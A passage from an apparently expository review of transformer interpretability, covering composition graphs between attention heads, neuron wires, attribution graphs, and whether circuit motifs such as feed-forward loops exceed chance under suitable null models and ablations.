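The link between the two heads is K-composition. Elhage and colleagues found it in a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, and showed that the induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens. A software bug left some connections out of their first diagram of the model. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

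In a motif search, this circuit is just two nodes and an edge, the same as every other connected pair in the graph. It is recognisable by what its two heads do. GPT-2 small does contain a larger pattern. Wang found that one previous-token head, L4H11 (head 11 of layer 4, counting from zero), has the strongest K-composition with all five induction heads. If all five connections count as edges, they form ten cases of one head connecting to two others. But as in the moth networks, the count of this pattern depends only on the nodes' degrees.

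*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranked the heads that feed into others in the same model. It found previous-token heads upstream of induction heads in 98% of its searches, at a median rank of 4. Duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, had a median rank of 2. The induction heads therefore also have strong inputs that the simple two-head account leaves out.

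### A census of seven models

Wang calculated the coupling coefficient for every possible connection in seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible connections between heads, three types for each of its 9,504 head pairs. The null model rotates one head's directions at random without changing the weight on each direction. The table gives the percentages of head pairs with Z-scores of at least 2 (above chance) and at most −2 (below chance).

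| Model | K-composition: above / below | Q-composition: above / below | V-composition: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
| GPT-2 small, trained | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| Pythia-160m after 1,000 steps | 61% / 0% | 73% / 0% | 15% / 7% |
| Pythia-160m, trained | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-6.9B, trained | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

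Averaged over the three types of composition, 70–89% of each trained model's head pairs score significantly above or below chance. The untrained models score close to chance, so training must cause these deviations. In Pythia-160m, most of the above-chance pairs appear within the first 1,000 training steps, and most of the below-chance pairs appear later. A score below chance means the later head reads little from the directions the earlier one writes to. Such scores are most common for V-composition, and Wang does not know why.

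### What a significant edge means

If nearly nine in ten pairs differ significantly from chance, significance is not a useful definition of an edge. So many pairs differ significantly partly because the null model allows very little variation. For one pair of heads in GPT-2 small, a C² of zero would have a Z-score of −36, so one standard deviation is only about 3% of the chance value, and a Z-score of 2 would put C² just 6% above chance. The pair's actual Z-score of 15.7 puts C² about 44% above chance. This is a C of 0.043, compared with 0.036 by chance, on a scale that runs to 1.

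The null model also treats each pair separately. In a trained model, many heads read from and write to the same directions, which raises the scores of many pairs at once. Rejecting the null model shows that training has aligned the heads' directions, but not that two particular heads are specifically matched to each other. Hubs cause a similar problem when connectomes are compared with Erdős–Rényi random graphs.

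Wang therefore selects edges by comparing each pair with others that have the same type of connection and are the same number of layers apart. The comparison uses the median and a measure of spread that extreme values hardly affect. A correction for multiple tests then aims to keep false edges to at most 5% of those selected. This leaves 1,051 of the 28,512 connections, or 3.7%. Using the ordinary mean and standard deviation instead would remove 61% of those edges, because the strongest connections inflate the standard deviation.

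An edge in this graph is a connection much stronger than is typical at that distance. If every pair were equally strongly connected, the graph would have no edges. The 5% limit also assumes that the scores of ordinary pairs follow a bell curve. If those scores have a longer tail on the high side, more than 5% of the edges could be ordinary pairs.

Connections between MLP neurons are easier to interpret, because most neuron pairs are no more aligned than expected by chance. GPT-2 small has about 623 million possible neuron pairs. If their directions were random, about 14 pairs would have an absolute cosine of at least 0.2, but the model has 140,927. In 2,066 pairs the absolute cosine is at least 0.5, which would essentially never happen by chance, and Wang calls these pairs wires. On ordinary text, the activity of wired neurons has a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03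 for random pairs. Wires resemble synapses more than the edges between heads do, because wires are rare, strong and associated with shared activity.

### The community that supports copying

Wang next divided GPT-2 small's head graph into communities with the Louvain method, which looks for groups with more links inside them than their members' degrees would predict. Two heads were linked if at least one of their three possible connections had passed the test. The main part of the graph has 133 heads and 717 links, and it split into five communities of 19 to 38 heads. All five induction heads were in the same community of 30. If heads were assigned at random to groups of these sizes, these five would end up together about once in 440 attempts.

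The division is not strong evidence of structure, because Louvain finds communities in almost any graph. The division's modularity, a measure of its quality, was 0.283. A standard approximation gives about 0.27 for a purely random graph with the same number of nodes and links, although hubs and differences in link strength would change this figure. However, ten runs of the method gave similar divisions, which is some evidence that the communities are real.

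An ablation experiment provides better evidence. Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy and measured how much lower its prediction error was on the copy. Wang then replaced the output of selected heads with its average and measured how much of this reduction disappeared.

| Heads ablated | Number of heads | Copying lost | Median loss for random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
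| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The community's other heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| L4H11 and the 24 others | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

L4H11 has the strongest K-composition with every induction head, but ablating it alone hardly affects copying, so a strong connection is not necessarily essential. Ablating L4H11 together with the 24 other heads causes much more damage than ablating L4H11 and the other 24 separately would suggest, probably because some of these heads can compensate for one another.

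The random sets matched the community in size and layers but not in how many links each head had, so some of the loss could come from removing well-connected heads. Results in other models are mixed. In GPT-2 medium, ablating the corresponding community removed 93.4% of copying, compared with 2.0% for random heads. In GPT-Neo, ablating random sets removed 63.5% or 97.1%, depending on how Wang chose them, so the result is uninformative. The community in Pythia-2.8B contains 443 of 1,024 heads, which is too many to identify a specific circuit. In every model, Wang removed whole heads and did not test the connections between them.

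A separate test shows more directly that the weights contain information about function. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly they connect to the five induction heads. Ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5% of copying, while ablating random neurons in the same layers removed 0.1%. Wang did not test the other four communities of heads, whose functions are unknown.

### Two directions that many heads share

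Wang also used the map to look for directions in the residual stream that matter for copying. Wang added up how strongly all the heads and the model's input and output matrices couple to each direction, then took the ten directions with the highest totals and chose the two with the highest ratio of positional to token information. Deleting both from the stream at every layer removed 82–96% of copying in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%.

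The damage extended to ordinary text, where prediction error rose by 1.3 to 9.7 nats, compared with at most 0.2 for random directions. Even a rise of 1.3 nats means that the model typically gives the correct next token only about a quarter of the probability it gave before. The two directions are clearly important, but the experiment does not show that they are mainly for copying. The three Pythia models also have no matrix of position information, so Wang estimated one from their activity. The choice of directions in those models therefore did not rely on weights alone.

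Shared directions can also create bi-fans, as the earlier example with angles showed, and the number of bi-fans grows quickly with the number of heads sharing a direction. If ten heads write strongly to one direction and ten later heads read from it, their connections contain 45 × 45 = 2,025 bi-fans, because each group of ten contains 45 pairs.

### Graphs built from activity

Neuroscientists who study whole brains often compare a graph of anatomical connections with a graph of regions whose activity rises and falls together. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for attention heads in *Transformer Connectomics*. Their weight-based graph adds up the sizes of the products RW for the three types of connection. Unlike Wang, they did not divide by the sizes of R and W, so heads with large weights have strong connections to many others. For the activity-based graph, they measured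 the size of each head's output at every token and correlated these sizes between heads. In their preferred version, they first removed the effect of the residual stream's overall size, which influences many heads at once.

Li and colleagues ran the Louvain method on the activity graph of GPT-2 small and compared the communities with a published circuit of 26 heads in seven roles. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured the agreement with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the communities are unrelated to the heads' roles and 1 if the two groupings are identical.

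| Comparison | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|
| Trained model, simple correlations | 0.41 |
| Trained model, effect of stream size removed | 0.37 |
| Trained model, roles shuffled among the 26 heads | About 0.17 |
| Model with random weights | 0.05 |

Shuffled roles are the more demanding baseline. With only 26 heads and seven roles, some agreement arises by chance, and this accounts for a little under half of the trained model's score. The rest is statistically significant, but position in the network could explain some of it. Heads in the same layer receive the same input and tend to have correlated activity, and heads with the same role are often in the same or neighbouring layers. The shuffling ignored layers, so shuffling roles only between heads in nearby layers would test this explanation.

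Li and colleagues looked for communities only in the activity-based graph, so the match came entirely from activity. Across all head pairs, the correlation between weight-based and activity-based connections was close to zero (−0.03 in GPT-2 small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B). It was higher in some parts of the networks, reaching 0.40 in the first third of Pythia-160M, but even that accounts for only 16% of the variation. Part of the mismatch may come from the measures, since the size of a head's output does not indicate what information it carries. Still, this result gives little reason to treat a strong weight-based connection as evidence that two heads work together.

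Li and colleagues also left out the MLPs. According to Elhage and colleagues, MLP layers contain two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Two heads with no direct connection could still interact through an MLP, and the graph would not show it.

Li and colleagues could check the method against a known feature of Llama-3.1-8B's design. Each layer has 32 heads in groups of four, and the heads in a group share their key and value weights. On average, 79.5% of a group's heads fell into the same activity-based community, compared with 68.5% after shuffling within layers. The shared weights would complicate a motif count, because the heads in a group have nearly identical incoming K- and V-connections. If two earlier heads both connect to one group, they form six bi-fans that come from the design rather than from learning.

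### Connections between features

Golimblevskaia and colleagues mapped connections between features instead, using the dot products described earlier. Their features came from transcoders, models trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept a connection if its Z-score, relative to the other weights from the same earlier layer, was above 3.

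This threshold lets through many accidental connections. The transcoders for Gemma-2-2B have about 16,000 features per layer, so if the weights follow a bell curve, about 22 connections from each earlier layer to a given feature will pass by chance. Golimblevskaia and colleagues therefore ran the model to check whether the tokens suggested by a feature's connections activate it. They confirmed a description based on such tokens for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the remaining features depend on context, which cannot be determined from the weights alone.

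One of their examples shows how a weight-based graph can miss a pattern. A feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "all". On the prompt "The team completed all", it received 8.91 units of input directly from the word's embedding and 8.03 from a feature in layer 18. The layer-18 feature received 60.67 from the embedding. These three connections form a feed-forward loop.

The weights from "all" to the layer-18 feature and from that feature to the layer-20 feature are both strong. But the tokens with the strongest direct weights to the layer-20 feature are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activates it. A graph of only the strongest weights would probably show a chain and three false connections instead of the loop. This is only one example, so it doesn't establish how often this happens, but it is a reason to be cautious about motif counts based on feature weights.

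### The missing motif counts

None of these studies counts patterns of three or more nodes. Yamagiwa and colleagues rank pairs of heads, Wang selects edges and groups heads into communities, Li and colleagues find communities in activity, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues trace the connections into individual features. Other recent studies summarise head graphs at a larger scale. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how widely connected or clustered the graphs are. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) finds that, in Llama-3.2-3B, the heads most important for a reasoning test are more likely than other heads to have most of their connection weight inside their own community.

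Dense communities can produce many feed-forward loops by chance, as in the earlier example of ten clusters of neurons, so finding communities does not replace counting motifs. No one has yet tested whether any small pattern of heads, neurons or features recurs in a language model's weights more often than its layers, degrees and shared directions would produce.

The calculation would be easy for Wang's head graph. Placing its 717 links at random among the 9,504 possible pairs would give about 163 feed-forward loops. If the three types of connection are kept separate, each of the loop's 27 versions would occur about 19 times, which is enough to count. Choosing a null model would be harder, because swapping links between the same two layers would preserve the layers and degrees but not the shared directions.

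Shuffling the query-key matrices among the heads of each layer, while leaving the output-value matrices in place, would also preserve the shared directions. Every K- and Q-connection between an output-value matrix and a query-key matrix would survive, so the number of bi-fans would stay the same. But the middle head B of a feed-forward loop would no longer have its original combination of inputs and outputs. If the original model had more loops than the shuffled versions, shared directions alone could not explain the excess, though it could still arise if heads with many inputs also tended to have many outputs.

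Neuron wires may be an even better place to look for motifs. If the 2,066 wires in GPT-2 small were placed at random, they would form about 70 two-step chains and almost certainly no feed-forward loops. Finding even a few loops would therefore be surprising, unless they could be explained by hubs, which are neurons with many wires. The count would still cover only potential connections, some of which may not be used on any text.

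## Patterns in graphs traced from single prompts

Attribution graphs leave out most unused connections, because each one shows only the features active on a single prompt. Researchers have noticed feed-forward loops in these graphs.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues build a graph in four steps:

1. They train a transcoder to imitate the model's MLP layers, with only about a hundred features active on any one token. In their preferred "cross-layer" version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
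2. They run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns and the divisors that normalise the residual stream. They also add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so that the output matches the original exactly.
3. They calculate direct effects. With attention and normalisation frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes, and each contribution becomes an edge. A feature with incoming edges of 5, 2 and −3 has a total input of 4.
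4. They prune the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

Pruning depends on how much each node influences the output. The program ignores the signs of each node's incoming edges and converts their weights to shares that add up to 1. To get a node's influence, it multiplies the shares along each path from the node to the output and adds the results. Suppose the output gets 50% of its input from B, 30% from A and 20% from D, while B gets 60% from A and 40% from C. A's influence is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, B's is 0.5, and C and D have 0.2 each. The default setting keeps the top nodes that together have up to 80% of the total influence, which here means A and B. A similar rule then removes weak edges. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

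The graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, so it has to be checked against the original model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature in the model. Predictions were much less accurate many layers after a change.

Freezing attention can also hide the most important step. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph has direct edges from the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it omits the induction circuit, which explains why the model attended to the first "Sally". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns.

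### Loops in the Dallas example

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They sorted the active features into groups by hand and described these connections, all of them positive:

| From | To |
|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas", "say Austin" |
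| "capital" | "say a capital" |
| "Texas" | "say Austin", the output |
| "say a capital" | "say Austin", the output |
| "say Austin" | The output |

The table contains three feed-forward loops. "Texas", for example, promotes the output both directly and through "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues call this a "coherent feedforward loop", meaning that the direct and indirect routes have the same effect. The term comes from the motif catalogue of Uri Alon, a systems biologist who co-wrote the 2002 study by Milo and colleagues.

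In tests of the graph, suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step.

Replacing "Texas" changes the direct and indirect routes together, so it does not show that the loops matter. A test of the loop would need to block one route and leave the other intact. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that, with attention frozen, their interventions are almost certain to confirm direct effects. The interventions are more informative about whether the indirect effects follow.

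The loop's proposed function in biology does not easily apply to transformers either. Milo and colleagues suggested that the loop could respond only to persistent inputs. In a single pass, a transformer computes each feature once at each position, so an input to the loop cannot persist or fade during that pass.

### Why shortcuts are expected

Because every layer can write directly to every later one, almost any three active features from successive layers at the same position form a feed-forward loop before pruning. Pruning removes most of these loops, but many should remain by chance. The Dallas table has six nodes and eight connections. If the nodes are put in order and each can connect to any later one, there are 15 possible connections. Choosing eight of these at random gives about 2.5 loops on average, so finding three is unremarkable. By the same reasoning, a pruned graph with 500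 nodes and 20,000 connections would have about 85,000 loops.

The transcoder itself can add shortcuts, as it did when cross-layer features replaced the chain of Copenhagen features. Ameisen and colleagues made two graphs from one prompt, an analogy about capital cities. The average path length from input to output was 2.3 with cross-layer features and 3.7 with features trained separately for each layer. The number of loops in a graph therefore depends partly on which transcoder researchers use.

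### What a sound motif test needs

Random graphs for this purpose must keep the order of the nodes. *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks* (Karrer and Newman, 2009) argues that networks such as citation networks have no cycles because their nodes have an order, so a null model should start from that order. Its model preserves each node's place in the order, in-degree and out-degree. A version adapted to attribution graphs would go through the nodes from first to last and connect each node's inputs to randomly chosen unused outputs of earlier nodes.

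Suppose a graph has four nodes in the order A, B, C, D. A has two outputs, B and C have one input and one output each, and D has two inputs. B's input must come from A. C's input comes from A or B with equal probability, and D receives the two remaining outputs. If C's input comes from A, the graph is a bi-parallel, with two routes from A to D, one through B and one through C. If it comes from B, the graph is a chain from A through B and C to D, plus a direct connection from A to D. Half of the random graphs are therefore bi-parallels, so finding one in a real graph with these degrees would mean little.

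Ignoring link direction can change the conclusion. In *Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks*, Goñi and Corominas-Murtra (2010) measured how the degrees of connected nodes relate to each other in real acyclic networks. These networks looked less disordered than random versions that did not preserve link direction, but close to random versions that did.

The only large count of motifs in attribution graphs is an informal census of 99 graphs, made with Circuit-Motifs, a tool by Michael J. Kenney listed on Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts such graphs. The feed-forward loop had a mean Z-score of 25.7, supposedly against random graphs that kept the degrees and let edges run only from earlier layers to later ones. But patterns with two-way connections had Z-scores near −15. Random graphs of the kind described could not contain two-way connections, so these patterns would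 have a count of zero in every graph and no Z-score. The null model therefore cannot be as described, and some of the loop's excess could come from the order of the layers. In a large, sparse graph with edges placed at random from earlier nodes to later ones, the loop is about an eighth more common than in random graphs that keep the degrees but ignore the order.

A single order is still too loose a constraint for an attribution graph. A feature can affect only features in later layers, and only at the same token or a later one. A feature on the third word of a prompt cannot affect one on the second word, however many layers separate them. Any swap of connections would have to stay within both limits.

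The null model should also preserve edge signs, for example by swapping edges only with others of the same sign. If 80% of edges are positive and their signs are independent, 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 61% of feed-forward loops will be coherent. Finding that most loops are coherent would therefore need no special explanation.

Pruning is harder to allow for. In the earlier example with A, B, C and D feeding an output, A had the most influence because it reached the output both directly and through B. The pruned graph consisted of A, B and the output, which form a feed-forward loop. Pruning tends to keep nodes with several routes to the output, which are likely to belong to feed-forward loops. Randomising a graph after pruning cannot correct for this.

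A better method would be to randomise the full graph, prune it by the same rule and then count its motifs. Researchers could randomise it by shuffling edge strengths among pairs of features with the same layers and positions, although this would not preserve each feature's total input or output. Swapping connections would not work because the full graph already has almost every permitted edge.

They would also need to repeat the count at several pruning settings. Ameisen and colleagues give the sizes of four graphs for one prompt, which asks for an acronym. Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that the graph includes.

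| Pruning threshold | Completeness | Nodes | Possible trios of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 | 2,162,940 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 | 419,220 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 | 26,235 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 | 2,925 |

### Comparing graphs of right and wrong answers

Some researchers compare two sets of attribution graphs with each other instead of with random graphs. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a Llama model that answered questions using retrieved documents. For each of three sets of questions, they compared 500 graphs of correct answers with 500 of incorrect ones. Each node in these graphs is a token, and each edge combines the effects of all the features at one token on those at another.

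The graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more connections. They also had fewer trios of unconnected nodes and more trios in which two nodes converge on a third. The extra connections could explain both differences in the trios. If 20% of the possible forward connections exist and are placed at random, 51% of trios have no connections and 3.2% have only two, which converge on one node. At 30%, the figures are 34% and 6.3%. The counts may still help detect wrong answers, but they do not show that converging patterns make answers correct.

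*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 57 failures on tests of coding, mathematics and following instructions, with detailed graphs for 23 of them. No single structural measure divided the failures into clear groups.

### Grouping features automatically

The Dallas diagram is simple because each node stands for a group of features. If the "Texas" group had five features and the "say Austin" group had four, all connected, the one loop from "Texas" through "say Austin" to the output would become 20 loops in the full graph. Counting motifs therefore requires a consistent way to group similar features, and grouping them by hand can take one to two hours per graph.

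*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated this for graphs of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its program measures how much each prompt token contributes to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. It scores the similarity of two neurons as the harmonic mean of their input and output similarities, averaged over the prompts on which both appear. Neurons need to be similar in both respects to be grouped together, because the harmonic mean is low when either similarity is low. For similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. A clustering program then sorts the neurons into however many groups the researchers choose.

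On prompts about state capitals, with 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. A language model then labelled the groups, and another model scored each label by using it to predict the group's input or output effects. Predictions from the automatic labels correlated with the real input effects almost as well as predictions from human labels did (an average of 0.774 versus 0.779), and correlated better with the real output effects (0.812 versus 0.648).

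Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method by asking GPT-5 mini to group the features in Gemma-2-2B's graphs based on written descriptions of them. On 100 questions like the Dallas one, GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. Suppressing the features in these groups made the correct answer less likely. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the automatic groups were at least about as easy to interpret as the human ones. But in arithmetic problems the labels were too coarse to show the known structure of the computation.

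The method also makes large searches affordable, at roughly 5 to 60 cents per graph. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text and had a language model select ten for people to review, who found two of them interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the traced model completed "the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water.

Patel and colleagues' method ignores each feature's layer, position and connections. They list this as a weakness, but ignoring the connections is an advantage in a motif search because the groups then do not depend on the wiring that researchers want to test. ADAG groups neurons partly by their effects, so members of a group will tend to have similar connections by design. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) takes a third approach, grouping features by their activity on a set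 of related prompts.

### From one prompt to the whole model

A pattern in one graph shows what happened on one prompt, and finding it in many graphs does not necessarily make it a pattern in the model. A hundred prompts about state capitals could produce a hundred loops that all use the same features and weights. This would show that the model reuses one loop, but not that it contains many copies. The Dallas and Oakland prompts come closer to showing many copies, because their diagrams have the same form but use different features for the state and its capital.

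Matching features between prompts is difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. With larger transcoders, individual features tended to be active on fewer of the prompts. A motif search could therefore miss a mechanism that the transcoder splits across several features.

Graphs traced from different prompts may still share a stable core. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how a model represents concepts such as toxicity, using 100 prompts for each concept. The outer parts of the graphs varied, but the features that best predicted the concept recurred more often than random features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) sorted the circuits from individual prompts into families and chose a representative for each. Counting motifs once per family would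 avoid treating near-identical traces as independent evidence.

Another option is to measure each feature's effects over many inputs. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) did this for Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov ablated each of 4,065 features in layer 5 and measured the effect on features in layers 6, 11 and 17 in 20 cells from one human cell line. An effect counted as an edge if it was large enough and consistent across cells. This produced 1,393,850 edges, half of them to features in layer 6.

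The median feature had 284 edges, and the most connected had 2,138. Kendiukhov describes this distribution as heavy-tailed and highlights 72 hubs with more than 1,000 edges each. These hubs are 1.8% of the features, and the published figures imply that they have between 5% and 11% of the edges, so most edges belong to ordinary features. Eight of the top 20 hubs had no known biological role, so an earlier study that traced only features with known roles would have missed them. But 46% of all the features had no known role, so the top hubs were not especially likely to lack one.

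This map cannot contain feed-forward loops, because every edge starts in layer 5 and none connects the later layers to one another. Ablating features in layers 6 and 11 as well would fill in the missing edges, but ablation measures a feature's total effect, including effects that pass through other features. If A affects C only through B, ablating A can still produce an edge from A to C, which would make a simple chain look like a feed-forward loop.

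## Ablation tests of whether parts are reused

Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out whether the copies of a recurring pattern do the same job. They also have to distinguish a motif in a brain, which is many copies of one pattern, such as the worm's 125 feed-forward loops, from a single part that serves many tasks, such as one attention head in a language model. Most of the evidence from language models concerns the second kind of reuse.

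Researchers usually measure reuse by how much the circuits for different tasks overlap, which cannot detect copies of the same pattern built from different components. Suppose a model performs five tasks, each using its own three attention heads, wired in the same way. The pattern occurs five times, but the circuits do not overlap at all, and ablating one trio damages only one task. If all five tasks instead depended on the same three heads, the circuits would overlap completely and ablating those heads would damage every task, even though the pattern would occur only once.

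### Shared attention heads in GPT-2

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The first is the name task described earlier, in which the model must work out that John gave the drink to Mary. Some heads detect the name that appears twice, inhibition heads make later heads attend less to it, and mover heads copy the remaining name.

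In the second task, the prompt lists three coloured objects and contains a question about the colour of one. Heads again detect the repeated word, which is now the object's name. "Content gatherer" heads then direct the mover heads towards the right colour, instead of away from the wrong ones.

Merullo and colleagues found the important heads by path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on a slightly different prompt and lets the change reach only chosen later parts of the model. The name circuit had 29 heads and the colour circuit had 28. Of the 32 distinct heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from GPT-2 Medium's 384 heads, would share about two.

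The overlap was much lower with a third task, in which the model had to complete a year so that it was later than another. Of the 18 components in the circuit for this task, four were also in the colour circuit and three were in the name circuit. But half of the 18 were MLP layers, which the comparison of the first two tasks left out.

GPT-2 Medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 93.7% when Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads, and one head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours. This also made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit, so the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works in much the same way in both tasks. The rise in accuracy does not show that the model could have solved the task itself, because the researchers supplied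 the answer by choosing which colours to suppress.

### Consistency and specificity

Two circuits can also share a component simply because every task needs it. For example, all three games on the 6502 chip needed many of the same transistors. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested for this problem in language models.

They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. The nodes were either components (attention heads and whole MLP layers) or individual MLP neurons. The experiment had four steps:

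1. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they made a second version with a different answer. They estimated each node's importance by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability. One attribution method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over five points between the two versions. The other, RelP, uses modified rules to calculate it.
2. They took the top 10% of nodes as the circuit for that example.
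3. They took the nodes that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits as the circuit for the task.
4. They ablated each task's circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task.

In the table, consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. If a task loses 60 points when its own circuit is ablated and an average of 59 when another task's circuit is ablated, the gap is 1 point. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of random nodes, as a share of the original accuracy.

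| Nodes and method | Median consistency | Specificity gap | Average necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 56% |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 11% |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 49% |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 50% |

Component circuits were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their tasks, since ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were specific but varied greatly between examples. The results were similar when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros. RelP's average gap of 5.4 points came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was 13 to 14 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

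The small number of components partly explains the overlap. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP layers, and a circuit for one example contains about 24 components. With EAP-IG, nearly all of those 24 are MLP layers. Regardless of the tasks, any two sets of 24 MLP layers out of 26 share at least 22, or 85% of the layers in the two sets combined. The random comparison also becomes unreliable, because only about two MLP layers remain outside the circuit to ablate instead.

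The overlap also appears in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 700 components. All six of its EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLP layers and three heads. One of these heads attends mostly to the token that marks the start of the text. Another attends to the tokens the task is about, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in the name task. This second head could do the same general job in each task, but its attention pattern alone cannot show that.

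Li and Subramani also used stricter circuits, whose components appeared in every example, to separate the components shared by two tasks' circuits from those found in only one. Ablating the shared components did the most damage in every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of accuracy on that task and an average of 25% on the others, so a component circuit can sometimes be fairly specific to its task.

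A model may solve different examples in the same way even though its neuron circuits have low consistency. In a test with learned features in Gemma-2-2B, ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the name-task examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own most important features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. Those differing features could be copies of one pattern, each handling different names. Comparing their connections would test this.

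### Consequences for motif searches

In Li and Subramani's tests, changing the discovery method altered a circuit more than changing the task did, which is a problem for any motif search that starts from discovered circuits. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of shared nodes divided by the number of nodes in either circuit. Component circuits for two different tasks, both found with EAP-IG, had an average overlap of 0.56, while circuits for the same task found with EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of 0.23.

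A circuit with a tenth of Llama-3.2-3B's components has 70 nodes. Two such circuits with an overlap of 0.56 share about 50 nodes, and about 36% of the three-node sets in one also occur in the other. With an overlap of 0.23, they share about 26 nodes and about 5% of the three-node sets. The choice of attribution method could therefore affect a list of three-node motifs more than the choice of task does.

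Circuits for different tasks are not independent samples either. If each circuit keeps all the connections among its nodes, the 14 MLP layers common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B form 364 feed-forward loops. Adding up the counts from the six circuits would count each of these loops six times. A better search would count each loop once and report only patterns that appear with both attribution methods. It would also need to compare the circuits with random sets of nodes of the same types in the same layers.

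### One adder for numbers, months and hours

Researchers can get stronger evidence of a shared computation by moving information from one task to another. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could in principle move six steps around it.

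For each task, Feucht and colleagues trained a program to find a few directions in the residual stream that carry a chosen piece of information. If the program succeeds, copying the values along these directions from one prompt to another changes the answer in a predictable way. The MLP in layer 18 combined the two inputs both in ordinary addition and in questions about months, weekdays and hours.

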